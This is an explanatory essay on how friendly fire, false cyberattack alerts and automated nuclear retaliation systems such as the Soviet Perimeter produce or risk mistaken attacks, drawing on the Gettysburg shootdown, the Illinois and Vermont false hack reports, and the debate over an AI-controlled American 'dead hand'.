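In December 2024 the Gettysburg was responsible for defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts against air attack. On the evening of the 21st, the carrier group struck targets in Yemen belonging to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country. The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans had expected. According to a US official cited in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the carrier group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. The crew therefore had good reason to expect more missiles.

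Returning fighters then appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the team that tracks and engages targets from its combat information center mistook them for cruise missiles. The team believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, according to an Air Force Times report on the investigation that the Navy released in December 2025. At about 11:25 p.m. GMT, already 22 December in the Red Sea, the cruiser fired an SM-2 anti-aircraft missile at an F/A-18F that was preparing to land.

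The aircraft had been refuelling other fighters. Its crew saw the launch and at first assumed the missile was meant for a drone. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected before it hit. About a minute later, a second F/A-18F was coming in to land when its crew saw another missile turn towards them. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly fighter but did not fire at it.

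### Machine faults and human faults

The Navy's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge mistakes firmly enough. It does not mention equipment. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed, but it also describes malfunctions in the cruiser's IFF and in the radar of an early-warning aircraft. The quoted passages of the investigation leave little doubt that equipment failures mattered.

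The table separates the two kinds of fault for each means of recognising the fighters or stopping the attack.

| Safeguard | Machine fault | Human decision or error |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Replies out of date, missing or not matched to other tracking data | The watch team did not know the system was faulty |
| Link 16, a data network that shares aircraft positions | Repeated outages, including about three hours that evening | The crew assumed it was working |
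| Radar | Malfunction on the early-warning aircraft | The cruiser reduced its own coverage while a helicopter landed |
| Voice radio | No fault reported | Crew members missed or ignored calls to cease fire |
| Supervision from the carrier | No fault reported | The officer on watch gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes |

The cruiser had regained radar cover only shortly before it fired the missiles. The watch had also just changed, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new people did not know about the IFF malfunction.

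The crew did not know about the fault, so a missing reply seemed to be much stronger evidence of a missile than it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the unknown tracks are missiles and half are friendly jets. If working IFF fails to get a reply from one friendly jet in 100, a track that gives no reply has about a 99 percent chance of being a missile. If faulty IFF fails to get a reply from half of them, the chance falls to about 67 percent. The screen looks the same in both cases, so the crew can allow for the fault only if someone has told them about it.

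Other ships shared some of the Gettysburg's faults. A Navy official told reporters that the fleet had found the IFF software problem "across the board" in other ships with Aegis, the combat system that links their sensors and weapons. The same software fault could therefore cause failures on many ships, which is known as a common-cause failure. After the shootdown, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

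Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, published a more detailed reconstruction before the Navy released its report. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he explains that the ship's system automatically sends an encrypted IFF query before a shot and will not fire if it receives a friendly reply. This safeguard fails if the reply doesn't arrive in time, and Eyer thinks software faults delayed IFF replies, position messages and reports identifying the fighter by its radar emissions.

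According to Eyer, one operator received a reply identifying the first fighter as friendly, but the cruiser lost track of the fighter when the crew reduced radar coverage for the helicopter. When it reappeared, someone labelled it a hostile missile. A second operator recognised the fighter's radar but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report stalled in the computer.

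Eyer relied on unnamed sources, so these details are less certain than the official findings. But the investigation confirms problems with IFF and with the position messages, and the Navy's later account of fleet-wide software faults fits his explanation. His claim that the faults made the engagement "inevitable" is too strong, since by his own account either operator might have prevented it by speaking up.

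### Why nobody stopped the cruiser in time

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. Houthi fire had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide, according to Fortune (2024), but the investigators found that in this case watch crews across the group had enough information and time, as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

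The captain had lost track of what was happening, and his team could not help him regain a clear picture. He was surprised that evening to learn that fighters returning from the strike had new orders to defend the ships, and he called his superiors to object. The cruiser's crew had not helped plan the strike. The ship had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The crew was therefore poorly prepared to notice when the display did not match the flight plan.

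Officers on the carrier could have overruled the cruiser. Eyer explains that the admiral and the battle watch captain, who supervised on the admiral's behalf, exercised "command by negation", which let the Gettysburg fire unless they intervened. At 11:25 the group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a track that the cruiser had identified as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain still did not order a halt for almost five minutes.

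The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order in the fifth minute could not have helped the second fighter. An earlier order might have helped, and the investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot. The delay also left the third fighter at risk.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found people throughout the chain of command had relied too heavily on the ship's technology. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted some responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its lack of proficiency. The Navy repaired the software and introduced 15 training initiatives.

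### Flight 752 and Kuwait

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the crew had not realigned the unit's radar after moving it, so its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees and the airliner seemed to be approaching the city as it climbed away from the airport. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the required approval. An Iranian general said that the operator had ten seconds to decide. A Canadian government team later called Iran's official account misleading and superficial, so these details are less certain than those from the British and American inquiries. If they are right,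 the approval rule should have prevented a launch when communications failed, but the operator could physically fire without approval.

First explanations of a shootdown can also be wrong. When three American jets were shot down over Kuwait in March 2026, early accounts blamed air defences, but later reports blamed a fighter pilot's error. In December, CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* said only that the jets were "mistakenly" shot down and cited no final finding on the cause.

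## Ordinary network traffic mistaken for a cyberattack

Patriot's software mistook a British Tornado for a missile because the aircraft's descent fitted a broad description of one. Network security software compares traffic with descriptions of attacks, and it can similarly mistake a harmless message for an attack. In 2011 an Illinois intelligence centre blamed a Russian intruder for a log-in by an American contractor on holiday. In 2016 an employee of a Vermont utility checked his email and set off an alert that led to reports of a Russian attack on the electric grid. No state is publicly known to have responded to such an error with weapons. But American and Russian nuclear doctrines allow a nuclear response to attacks on command and warning systems, and their wording does not exclude cyberattacks.

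### How software flags an intruder

An intrusion detection system inspects network traffic and raises an alert when it resembles an attack. Most systems combine several tests, and harmless traffic can fail any of them.

| Test | What sets off an alert | How harmless traffic can match |
|---|---|---|
| Known addresses | Contact with an internet address that attackers have used | Ordinary users share the same server, or the attackers have moved on |
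| Signatures | Code or a sequence of messages that appeared in earlier attacks | An ordinary program contains the same sequence |
| Unusual patterns | Activity at an abnormal volume, time or place | An employee logs in from abroad, or a new device misbehaves |

Lists of malicious addresses and attack signatures catch only attacks that someone has already recorded. A test for unusual patterns can catch a new kind of attack, but it also flags harmless changes in traffic, including those caused by repairs and upgrades.

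Real attacks are rare, so most alerts can be false even when the software is accurate, as with Patriot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network carries ten million connections a day and ten of them are hostile. If the software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless connections, it will raise about 1,000 false alerts a day, and fewer than one alert in 100 will be real.

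Even a correct alert does not identify the person behind the traffic, because an internet address belongs to a machine that anyone may be using. It also does not show whether an intruder wants to steal information, damage something or just look around.

### Illinois, 2011: a log-in from Russia

On 8 November 2011 an employee of a small water district near Springfield, Illinois, noticed problems with the computer system that controlled its equipment. According to the state's first account, quoted in Control Global's *Illinois Water Hack Causes Confusion* (2011), a repair company checked the system's logs, found a connection from a Russian internet address and concluded that someone had hacked in. The contractor reported this to the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Sorry Vladimir, our bad*. On 10 November the state's terrorism and intelligence centre issued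 a report alleging that an intruder in Russia had switched the system on and off until a pump burnt out.

The Russian address was genuine because Jim Mimlitz, whose company had helped set up the system, had logged in by mobile phone to solve a problem while on holiday in Russia, five months before the pump failed. The Associated Press (2011) reported that investigators assumed someone had stolen his password and that nobody phoned to ask him. A call to Mimlitz could have settled the case almost as fast as the call to NORAD that exposed the false missiles of June 1980 within minutes.

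ICS-CERT, the government's response team for industrial control systems, heard about the report on 16 November. According to its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), staff examined a log file and could not confirm any intrusion, so they went to the site, interviewed employees and inspected the equipment. On 23 November, ICS-CERT and the FBI announced that they had found no evidence of an intrusion and that there had been no malicious traffic from Russia or any other foreign source. They were still working out why the pump had failed.

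The state centre had relied on raw, unconfirmed data, and its report had leaked to the press. The Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office also circulated the false claim to Congress and the intelligence agencies, according to a Senate report summarised in the ACLU's *DHS Issued False 'Water Pump Hack' Report; Called It a 'Success'*. The department defended the office's report as a success because it had generated "interest". An official who expects credit for passing on an alarm, or blame for holding one back, has little reason to check it first. The Russian general who passed on the radar alert in 1995 was in a similar position.

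### Vermont, 2016: an email account on a watch list

On 29 December 2016 the Department of Homeland Security released a list of internet addresses and other signs it linked to "Grizzly Steppe", its name for a Russian hacking operation against American targets, including the Democratic Party. The next morning Burlington Electric, a Vermont utility, began checking its traffic against the list. When an employee opened his Yahoo email, his laptop contacted one of the listed addresses. Lunderville, the utility's manager, told WNPR that his staff immediately took the laptop off the business network and alerted the authorities.

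That evening The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the American electric grid. On Saturday, according to VTDigger, Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont condemned Russian hackers for trying to gain the ability to shut down the grid "in the middle of winter". But the laptop was not connected to the grid, and the Post withdrew its claim a day after publishing it, in an editor's note that Seven Days' *Morning Read* (2017) reprinted.

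By Monday the rest of the story also appeared to be wrong. Officials had told the utility that traffic with the same address occurred elsewhere in the country and that they thought it might be benign, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*. The software had correctly matched an address to the list, but the match was weak evidence of Russian hacking because millions of people use Yahoo's email servers every day, and many innocent users would produce the same match.

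Investigators later found malicious software on the laptop, which could easily have seemed to confirm the alert. Fortune (2017) identifies the software as Neutrino, a common program that criminals spread through online advertising, and considers a link with the Russian operation unlikely. A thorough search of a suspect computer may well turn up malicious software, but this supports the original suspicion only if it points to the same attacker.

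### The Pentagon, 1998: real intruders, wrong country

In February 1998 intruders really did break into American military computers. An FBI memorandum of 25 February listed at least 11 systems compromised since the start of the month, all unclassified. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called it the "most organized and systematic" attack the Pentagon had yet seen, according to the National Security Archive, which published records on the episode in 2023. Hamre told President Clinton early on that the intrusions might be the first shots of a real cyber war, perhaps by Iraq, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*.

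The evidence against Iraq was circumstantial but looked coherent. Iraq had been obstructing weapons inspectors, and the United States was sending some 2,000 marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf. Investigators traced part of the intruders' route through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The intruders had also reached logistics and administrative systems, which George Tenet, the director of the CIA, described as central to deploying American forces. An enemy trying to delay that deployment might have targeted those systems.

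The intruders were two 16-year-olds in California and a teenager in Israel, Ehud Tenebaum, who guided them. They had only routed their traffic through Emirnet. The timing suggested a motive only because American forces were on their way to the Gulf. Officers at Strategic Air Command had faced a similar problem in November 1961, when they lost contact with their radars during the Berlin crisis.

Investigators corrected the error through ordinary police work. They got a court order to intercept the intruders' data and used the results to obtain a search warrant. According to an FBI document in the Archive's collection, agents searched the two Californians' homes on 25 February, more than three weeks after the first intrusions, and both confessed in front of their parents. Hamre had raised Iraq only as a possibility, which left the investigators free to follow the evidence elsewhere.

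### November 2026: a flood of connection attempts

The fault that grounded American flights on 13 November 2026 closely resembled the ping in the hypothetical case. New routers at a radio site in Arkansas and a radar site in Texas began sending connection attempts across the air traffic control network. Rebecca Guy, the technology chief of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said they were "pinging our network at a very high rate", about a thousand connections every four or five seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday*. Connection attempts, like NORAD's line-check messages, do not themselves report any event. But attackers also overload networks by flooding them with requests, so a fault of this kind can look like an attack.

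The flood overwhelmed older parts of the network. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that radar and radio signals cut in and out across 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic, on both primary and backup lines. Controllers noticed the trouble at 3:36 p.m. Eastern time, and the FAA stopped departures 18 minutes later, according to IBTimes UK's *What Caused the US FAA Ground Stop*. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely. Stopping departures was the right precaution for either a fault or an attack, so the FAA could act before finding the cause or blaming anyone.

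Several circumstances could have supported a wrong accusation. Within a week of the outage, failures also hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) reports that the researcher Rohit Krishnan found this was probably the worst run of technology outages since August 2013. The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* recounts that Senator Josh Hawley doubted the harmless explanations and told reporters that, if it was all coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world". Iran was a possible suspect, as the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a House hearing on 18 November that Iranian threats had "dramatically increased".

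Officials did not make the connection that their predecessors had considered in 1998. On the first day, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said there was no sign of an attack but that nothing was completely certain. By 16 November he said he was 98 percent confident. His reasons, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026), were that nobody had claimed responsibility and that officials had seen no hostile traffic and no traces of anyone entering or leaving the networks. The lack of a claim was weak evidence, since a state hiding its role would also keep quiet. The lack of traces was stronger evidence if the people monitoring the networks could have found them. At the hearing, an FBI official said there was "no indication whatsoever" of malicious activity, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related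 to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*.

Engineers provided the best evidence by finding the faults. On 1 December the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a contractor's technician in Arkansas had been trying to connect equipment to a fibre line, unaware that the line was faulty. The technician forced the change through, which set off the flood on a backup copper line, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). The contractor blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, while the manufacturer of the new ones said they had worked as intended, but neither blamed an attacker.

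Hawley was right that the cluster was unusual, but separate failures can share a background cause that isn't an attack. AI models are finding far more software flaws than before, and organisations are hurrying to repair them. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security release for November 2026 covered 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier. Clayton attributed the NSA's outage to a patch. The explanation does not fit every case equally well. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), reports that Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, without specifying the fix's purpose. If hurried repairs do cause more outages, investigators will have more harmless failures to separate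 from real attacks.

### Firing back without a person

All of these errors reached people who could check them before anyone retaliated. In August 2014 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor who had leaked the agency's secrets, told Wired magazine that the NSA was developing software called MonsterMind. He said it would constantly search internet traffic for patterns of known or suspected attacks and could strike back at the apparent source without human involvement.

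The existence of an automatic counter-attack remains unconfirmed. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, a wire report on the interview, notes that the NSA declined to discuss specifics and said only that Snowden should return to face the charges against him. Snowden described the programme as "in the works", so even if his account was accurate, the NSA may never have switched it on.

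Defenders have good reason to automate some responses, since malicious software can spread faster than people can react. But blocking traffic and counter-attacking carry very different risks. If Burlington Electric's software had automatically blocked the suspicious address, an employee might have lost access to his email until someone lifted the block. A counter-attack damages a computer belonging to someone else, who may have done nothing wrong.

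The likely victim of automated retaliation would often be a bystander, because attackers relay their traffic through other people's machines or forge its origin. Snowden gave the example of someone in China making an attack appear to come from Russia: "And then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital." In the 1998 case, an automatic reply to the last visible address could have hit Emirnet, or the computer of a private citizen who told Air Force investigators that someone had used it to break into military machines. In the Illinois case, the target would have been whichever Russian network carried an American's telephone connection. A third party could also choose its relays to provoke a fight between two states.

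Software could try to trace the traffic back to its real source before firing, but this is slow and often incomplete. A House subcommittee concluded in 2010 that tracing might help find an attack's origin afterwards, but that tracing every interaction was impractical and "quite likely unconstitutional". Waiting for a reliable trace would also lose much of the speed that automation was meant to provide.

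A counter-attack can do more damage than intended even when people direct it. Snowden also claimed that the NSA accidentally disabled a major Syrian router while trying to hack it in 2012, temporarily cutting off the country's internet access. The NSA has not confirmed this either. If a counter-attack cut communications between two hostile nuclear states, each could take the other's silence for a sign of attack.

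### From a network fault to nuclear doctrine

A cyberattack could be grounds for nuclear use even if it does not involve missiles. In the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration wrote that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples included attacks on civilian infrastructure and on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. The passage neither mentioned cyberattacks nor excluded them. In the 2022 review, the Biden administration still gave nuclear weapons a role in deterring high-consequence non-nuclear strategic attacks.

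Russia's principles on nuclear deterrence, which President Putin approved in November 2024, similarly allow Russia to consider nuclear use if an adversary acts against critical state or military facilities whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. The Russian term for the adversary's action, *vozdeistvie*, is broader than "attack" and could cover interference through a network.

Under either policy, officials would have to judge whether a failure was deliberate, which state caused it and what that state intended. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, explains why they could misjudge intent. Many satellites, radars and communication links now serve both nuclear and conventional forces, an overlap he calls entanglement. In a conventional war, an enemy would have ordinary military reasons to attack them, but the state that owned them might conclude that the enemy was preparing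 a nuclear strike. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning".

Acton extends the concern to spying. An intruder who copies information from an NC3 network may need much the same access as one who plans to disable it. If defenders found the intruder's software during a crisis, they might not be able to tell quickly whether it could also do damage. The spy's government might only want to find out whether the other side was preparing to attack, but the other side could mistake the intrusion for preparation for an attack on them.

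Acton also describes a "damage-limitation window", in which a state that was losing its warning and command systems might fear that it would soon be unable to limit the damage from a nuclear attack, and might escalate while it still could. A state could feel this pressure even if it correctly identified the enemy's purpose as conventional. In *Entanglement*, the Russian specialists Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov think politicians and military experts underestimate such dangers because they expect escalation to be deliberate.

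The main objection to the idea that a stray network message could lead to a nuclear launch is that these doctrines permit a response but do not make it automatic. Under American policy, a president would have to decide that the attack was grave enough, and could choose sanctions, a conventional strike or no response. Governments also keep the wording vague on purpose, so that an adversary cannot be sure which attacks would provoke retaliation. Experience so far supports the objection. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, published in 2025, lists escalation within cyberspace "but not Yet Out of It" among the features of cyber conflict.

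The objection is convincing for a network alarm in isolation. It is weaker when a suspected intrusion coincides with a missile warning, because the suspicion could change how officers interpret their screens. Empty sensor displays reassured officers in June 1980, but they could not reassure officers as much if those officers thought an enemy had broken into the warning network. During the intrusions of 1998, US Pacific Command warned its staff, "Do not assume trusted relationships exist," and told them to review even activity from military and government addresses.

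Suspicion of the network could also help by making officers doubt a false attack warning that appeared on it. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger. A president deciding whether to launch on warning would have only minutes, and investigators would be unlikely to establish in that time whether an intrusion was real. They needed three days to clear up the Vermont alert, 13 days to correct the Illinois report and more than three weeks to find the teenagers.

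## Perimeter and proposals to automate nuclear retaliation

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate after a nuclear attack had killed its leaders or cut them off from their forces. Its designers treated lost contact as a sign of attack, as SAC's officers had in November 1961. But lost contact alone could not start a launch, because someone had to switch the system on beforehand and sensors had to detect nuclear explosions. A greater danger is an event that meets several of these conditions at once. In 2019 two American deterrence specialists proposed a system for the United States that could respond before any nuclear explosions occurred.

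### From a coded message to missiles in flight

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, published the first details, which came from Russians who had designed and operated the system. He described this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Equipment at the station monitors its links to the General Staff and checks for nuclear explosions.
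3. If the links break and explosions occur, the station forms a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to command rockets up to 600 miles away.
4. The command rockets take off and, during a flight of about 30 minutes, broadcast the order to nuclear missiles across the country. These missiles can fire without any action by their own crews.

The Soviet military tested the last two steps on 13 November 1984. A rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

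Blair wrote that the radio station needed only a small team to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had helped build Perimeter, described a larger role for the crew to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, explains that the system used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for explosions. If it found signs of one and the line to the General Staff was dead, it transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. Yarynich stressed that the crew was not required to launch.

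### What is known and what is rumour

Almost everything publicly known about Perimeter comes from interviews. In 1993 some American intelligence analysts thought such a system was unlikely but possible, according to a New York Times report carried by the Roanoke Times (1993). The evidence that it exists is now much stronger. Two other former insiders confirmed it to Thompson, and Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has discussed it openly.

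The claim that Perimeter was fully automatic has much weaker support. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) likens it to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, with a computer waiting for evidence of an attack. The Moscow Times (2020) cites reports that it would trigger missile launches automatically. Yarynich said that before 1985 Soviet designers proposed systems with no human involvement, but that the high command rejected them all. Although he was proud of Perimeter and had reason to emphasise its safeguards, he knew the system first-hand.

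Some of the disagreement may be about different stages of a launch. Once the bunker crew had decided to launch, the command rockets and missiles could do the rest without anyone else, so "automatic" fairly describes the later steps. Blair was uneasy about leaving launch orders to a few people "with so much automation", according to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, which the National Security Archive quotes.

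Thompson dates Perimeter's entry into service to 1985, so the full system was probably not operating during Petrov's false alarm in 1983. Its present condition is uncertain. In 2009 Thompson told ABC News, for *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that it was still in place but on lower alert, and Podvig called it "just another cog in the machine". In an interview published by 2019, Yesin described it as improved and working. President Putin urged officials in November 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, but his quoted remarks were about these systems in general. Perimeter probably still exists in some form, but there is no good public evidence of how Russia would use it or what its sensors would now have to detect before a launch.

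### What a false "no contact" signal could do

In Yarynich's version, Perimeter's conditions form a logical AND, which means that every one of them must be true:

launch = switched on AND explosion detected AND contact lost AND crew decides to fire

The table shows how far a false loss of contact could get.

| Switched on? | Explosion detected? | Contact lost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes, falsely | Nothing happens |
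| Yes | No | Yes, falsely | The crew receives no authority to launch |
| Yes | Yes | No | The system waits, then shuts down if no further signs of attack appear |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, falsely | The crew can launch although the leaders are alive |

Thompson puts the wait in the third case at between 15 minutes and an hour. Surviving leaders could use that time to find out what had happened and decide whether to retaliate.

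A false loss of contact would therefore be most dangerous after a real explosion. If a nuclear weapon detonated by accident during a crisis, with Perimeter already on, leaders in Moscow might correctly conclude that nobody had attacked them. But the crew in the bunker would not know this if a fault had cut their line to Moscow. Slate asked whether a terrorist's bomb could trigger the system. According to Yarynich, it could not while Perimeter was switched off, and even in a crisis the crew would still have to choose to launch.

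### One event, several conditions

Like backup lines, Perimeter's conditions give strong protection only if they are unlikely to fail together. The chance of a false explosion report and a loss of contact on the same day is

P(explosion report and lost contact) = P(explosion report) × P(lost contact, given an explosion report)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensors falsely report an explosion on one day in 10,000 and all the lines fail on one day in 1,000. If the two faults are independent, they coincide once in ten million days. But if half of the events that cause a false report also cut all the lines, they coincide once in 20,000 days, 500 times as often. During a month-long crisis, the chance that the crew would wrongly receive launch authority would rise from about one in 330,000 to about one in 670.

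A large natural disaster could cause several of these conditions at once. An earthquake can shake seismic sensors and break communication lines, and if it damages a reactor, it may also release radiation. In Japan in 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima nuclear plant, and the first of several explosions there came about a day later. Whether Perimeter could mistake such a sequence for a nuclear strike depends on how many kinds of sensor must give a warning and how close together the warnings must come, neither of which is public.

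When Thompson asked Yarynich about an earthquake, a reactor meltdown, a power failure and a computer virus happening at the same time, Yarynich answered that a person would still have to act before Perimeter could launch. Leaders would also have no reason to switch the system on because of an earthquake, so the disaster could lead to a launch only if it happened during a crisis. That makes this route to a launch very unlikely.

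A conventional strike is more worrying because it would come during a war or crisis, when Perimeter might already be on. Bracken (2024) notes that attacks aimed at weapons can also disrupt communications. Bombing missile bases and command posts could cut the lines to the bunker while producing ground shock and blast. Conventional bombs are much weaker than nuclear weapons and produce no fallout, so well-designed sensors should be able to distinguish them. But a bomb that hit a warhead store could scatter radioactive material, as the crash near Thule did in 1968.

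An attacker might also cut the lines on purpose, to stop the other side from launching its missiles. Jones (2019) warns in *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that this could "trigger unexpected actions" by the target's nuclear forces and leaders. For example, cutting off the General Staff would meet one of Perimeter's conditions for giving launch authority to the bunker.

The crew's decision also depends on the other conditions. Thompson pointed out that an officer in the bunker would be isolated, trained to follow checklists and surrounded by signs that his country had been destroyed. Those signs would come from the same sensors and dead communication lines that had given him launch authority, so he might have no way to check them. Asked what he would do in the officer's place, Yarynich said, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

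### Leaders who can afford to wait

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. After the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and impact. With Perimeter, leaders who received an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait. No explosions would follow if the warning was false, and if it was true, the Soviet Union could still retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

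A simple model shows why this could matter. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is real and *r* the chance that the country could still retaliate after waiting. Let *V* be the harm of losing the ability to retaliate and *C* the harm of launching because of a false alarm. A leader who weighs only these harms will launch if

*p*(1 − *r*)*V* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If *V* and *C* are equal and waiting would destroy any chance of retaliation (*r* = 0), the leader launches once the warning seems more than 50 percent likely to be real. Petrov put the odds that his alarm was real at 50 percent. If retaliation after waiting is 90 percent certain, the threshold rises to about 91 percent. Most people would consider starting a nuclear war by mistake far worse than failing to retaliate against a real attack, which would make *C* larger than *V* and raise both thresholds.

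The argument has some merit, because explosions at home are much better evidence of an attack than a radar track. But it depends on leaders trusting Perimeter enough to wait, and neither man gave Thompson an example of a leader who had done so. It also requires leaders to switch the system on in a crisis, when a conventional strike or a broken communications line is most likely. Perimeter therefore makes leaders less likely to launch too early, but adds a risk that a bunker crew will launch by mistake.

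Perimeter could restrain Soviet leaders while it was secret, but it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson he had never heard of it, and the Soviet Union's lead arms negotiator at the time said nobody had told him about it. American planners could have considered attacking Soviet command posts without knowing that this might transfer launch authority to a few officers in a bunker.

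A state can also assure retaliation by relying more on people. From 1961 to 1990 the United States always had a command post in the air, with a crew that could order missile launches if ground command centres were destroyed, and it told the Soviet Union so. Blair wrote that American commanders also had advance authority to retaliate in conditions like Perimeter's, such as lost contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He wanted the president to revoke that authority because people can misread a lost connection too.

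### The case for an American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that new Russian and Chinese weapons could leave a president too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might arrive six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles might escape detection. Such weapons could destroy the command system before anyone gave an order.

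They consider three conventional remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could put its own fast weapons near its adversaries to push them into arms control talks. Their fourth option is a command system based on artificial intelligence. The president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, select one of those responses and direct forces to carry it out.

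This would remove most of Perimeter's conditions, leaving only

launch = switched on AND software detects an attack

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 would not have met Perimeter's requirement that nuclear explosions be detected, but the proposed system would have had to recognise each alarm as false from the warning data. The realistic test scenario of November 1979 would have been especially dangerous.

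Lowther and McGiffin are less committed to this option than their title suggests. They write that artificial intelligence has failed in many ways and that nuclear war offers no chance to learn by repetition. At one point they suggest, much more modestly, that artificial intelligence may be best suited to helping people detect attacks and choose among plans. They say their main concern is the shrinking time for decisions, whichever remedy the United States adopts. They returned to the subject in March 2024 with *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks.

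In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputes Lowther and McGiffin's account of how the time to respond is shrinking. Russia's hypersonic glider Avangard is harder to track than an ordinary missile, but it is slower over a long route and so gives leaders more warning. The nuclear torpedo Poseidon can threaten ports but could hardly reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. The age of that threat does not make it small, however, so Lowther and McGiffin's concern about a surprise attack from nearby survives his criticism.

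O'Brien's stronger objection to automation is that in a war, an enemy would feed false data to sensors and attack the networks that carry their reports. Lowther and McGiffin mention a computer that mastered the board game Go, but a Go player always knows where the pieces are. A program that reacted to every missing feed could launch by mistake, while one that ignored missing feeds might fail in the kind of attack it was built for. O'Brien prefers cheaper ways to protect human decisions, such as more mobile command posts, sealed orders aboard submarines and in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft.

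In *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz says that the United States does not need such speed while it has forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike comes only after Americans have suffered a first one. This is true, but an automated launch would not stop missiles already in flight. Its advantage would have to come from deterring the attack or destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired.

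Peter W. Singer of the think tank New America told Motherboard that striking first was the worst of the suggestions, because it would lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons. A president acting on intelligence about an enemy's plans would have even less evidence than one responding to a missile warning.

### Testing automated threats on the public and MPs
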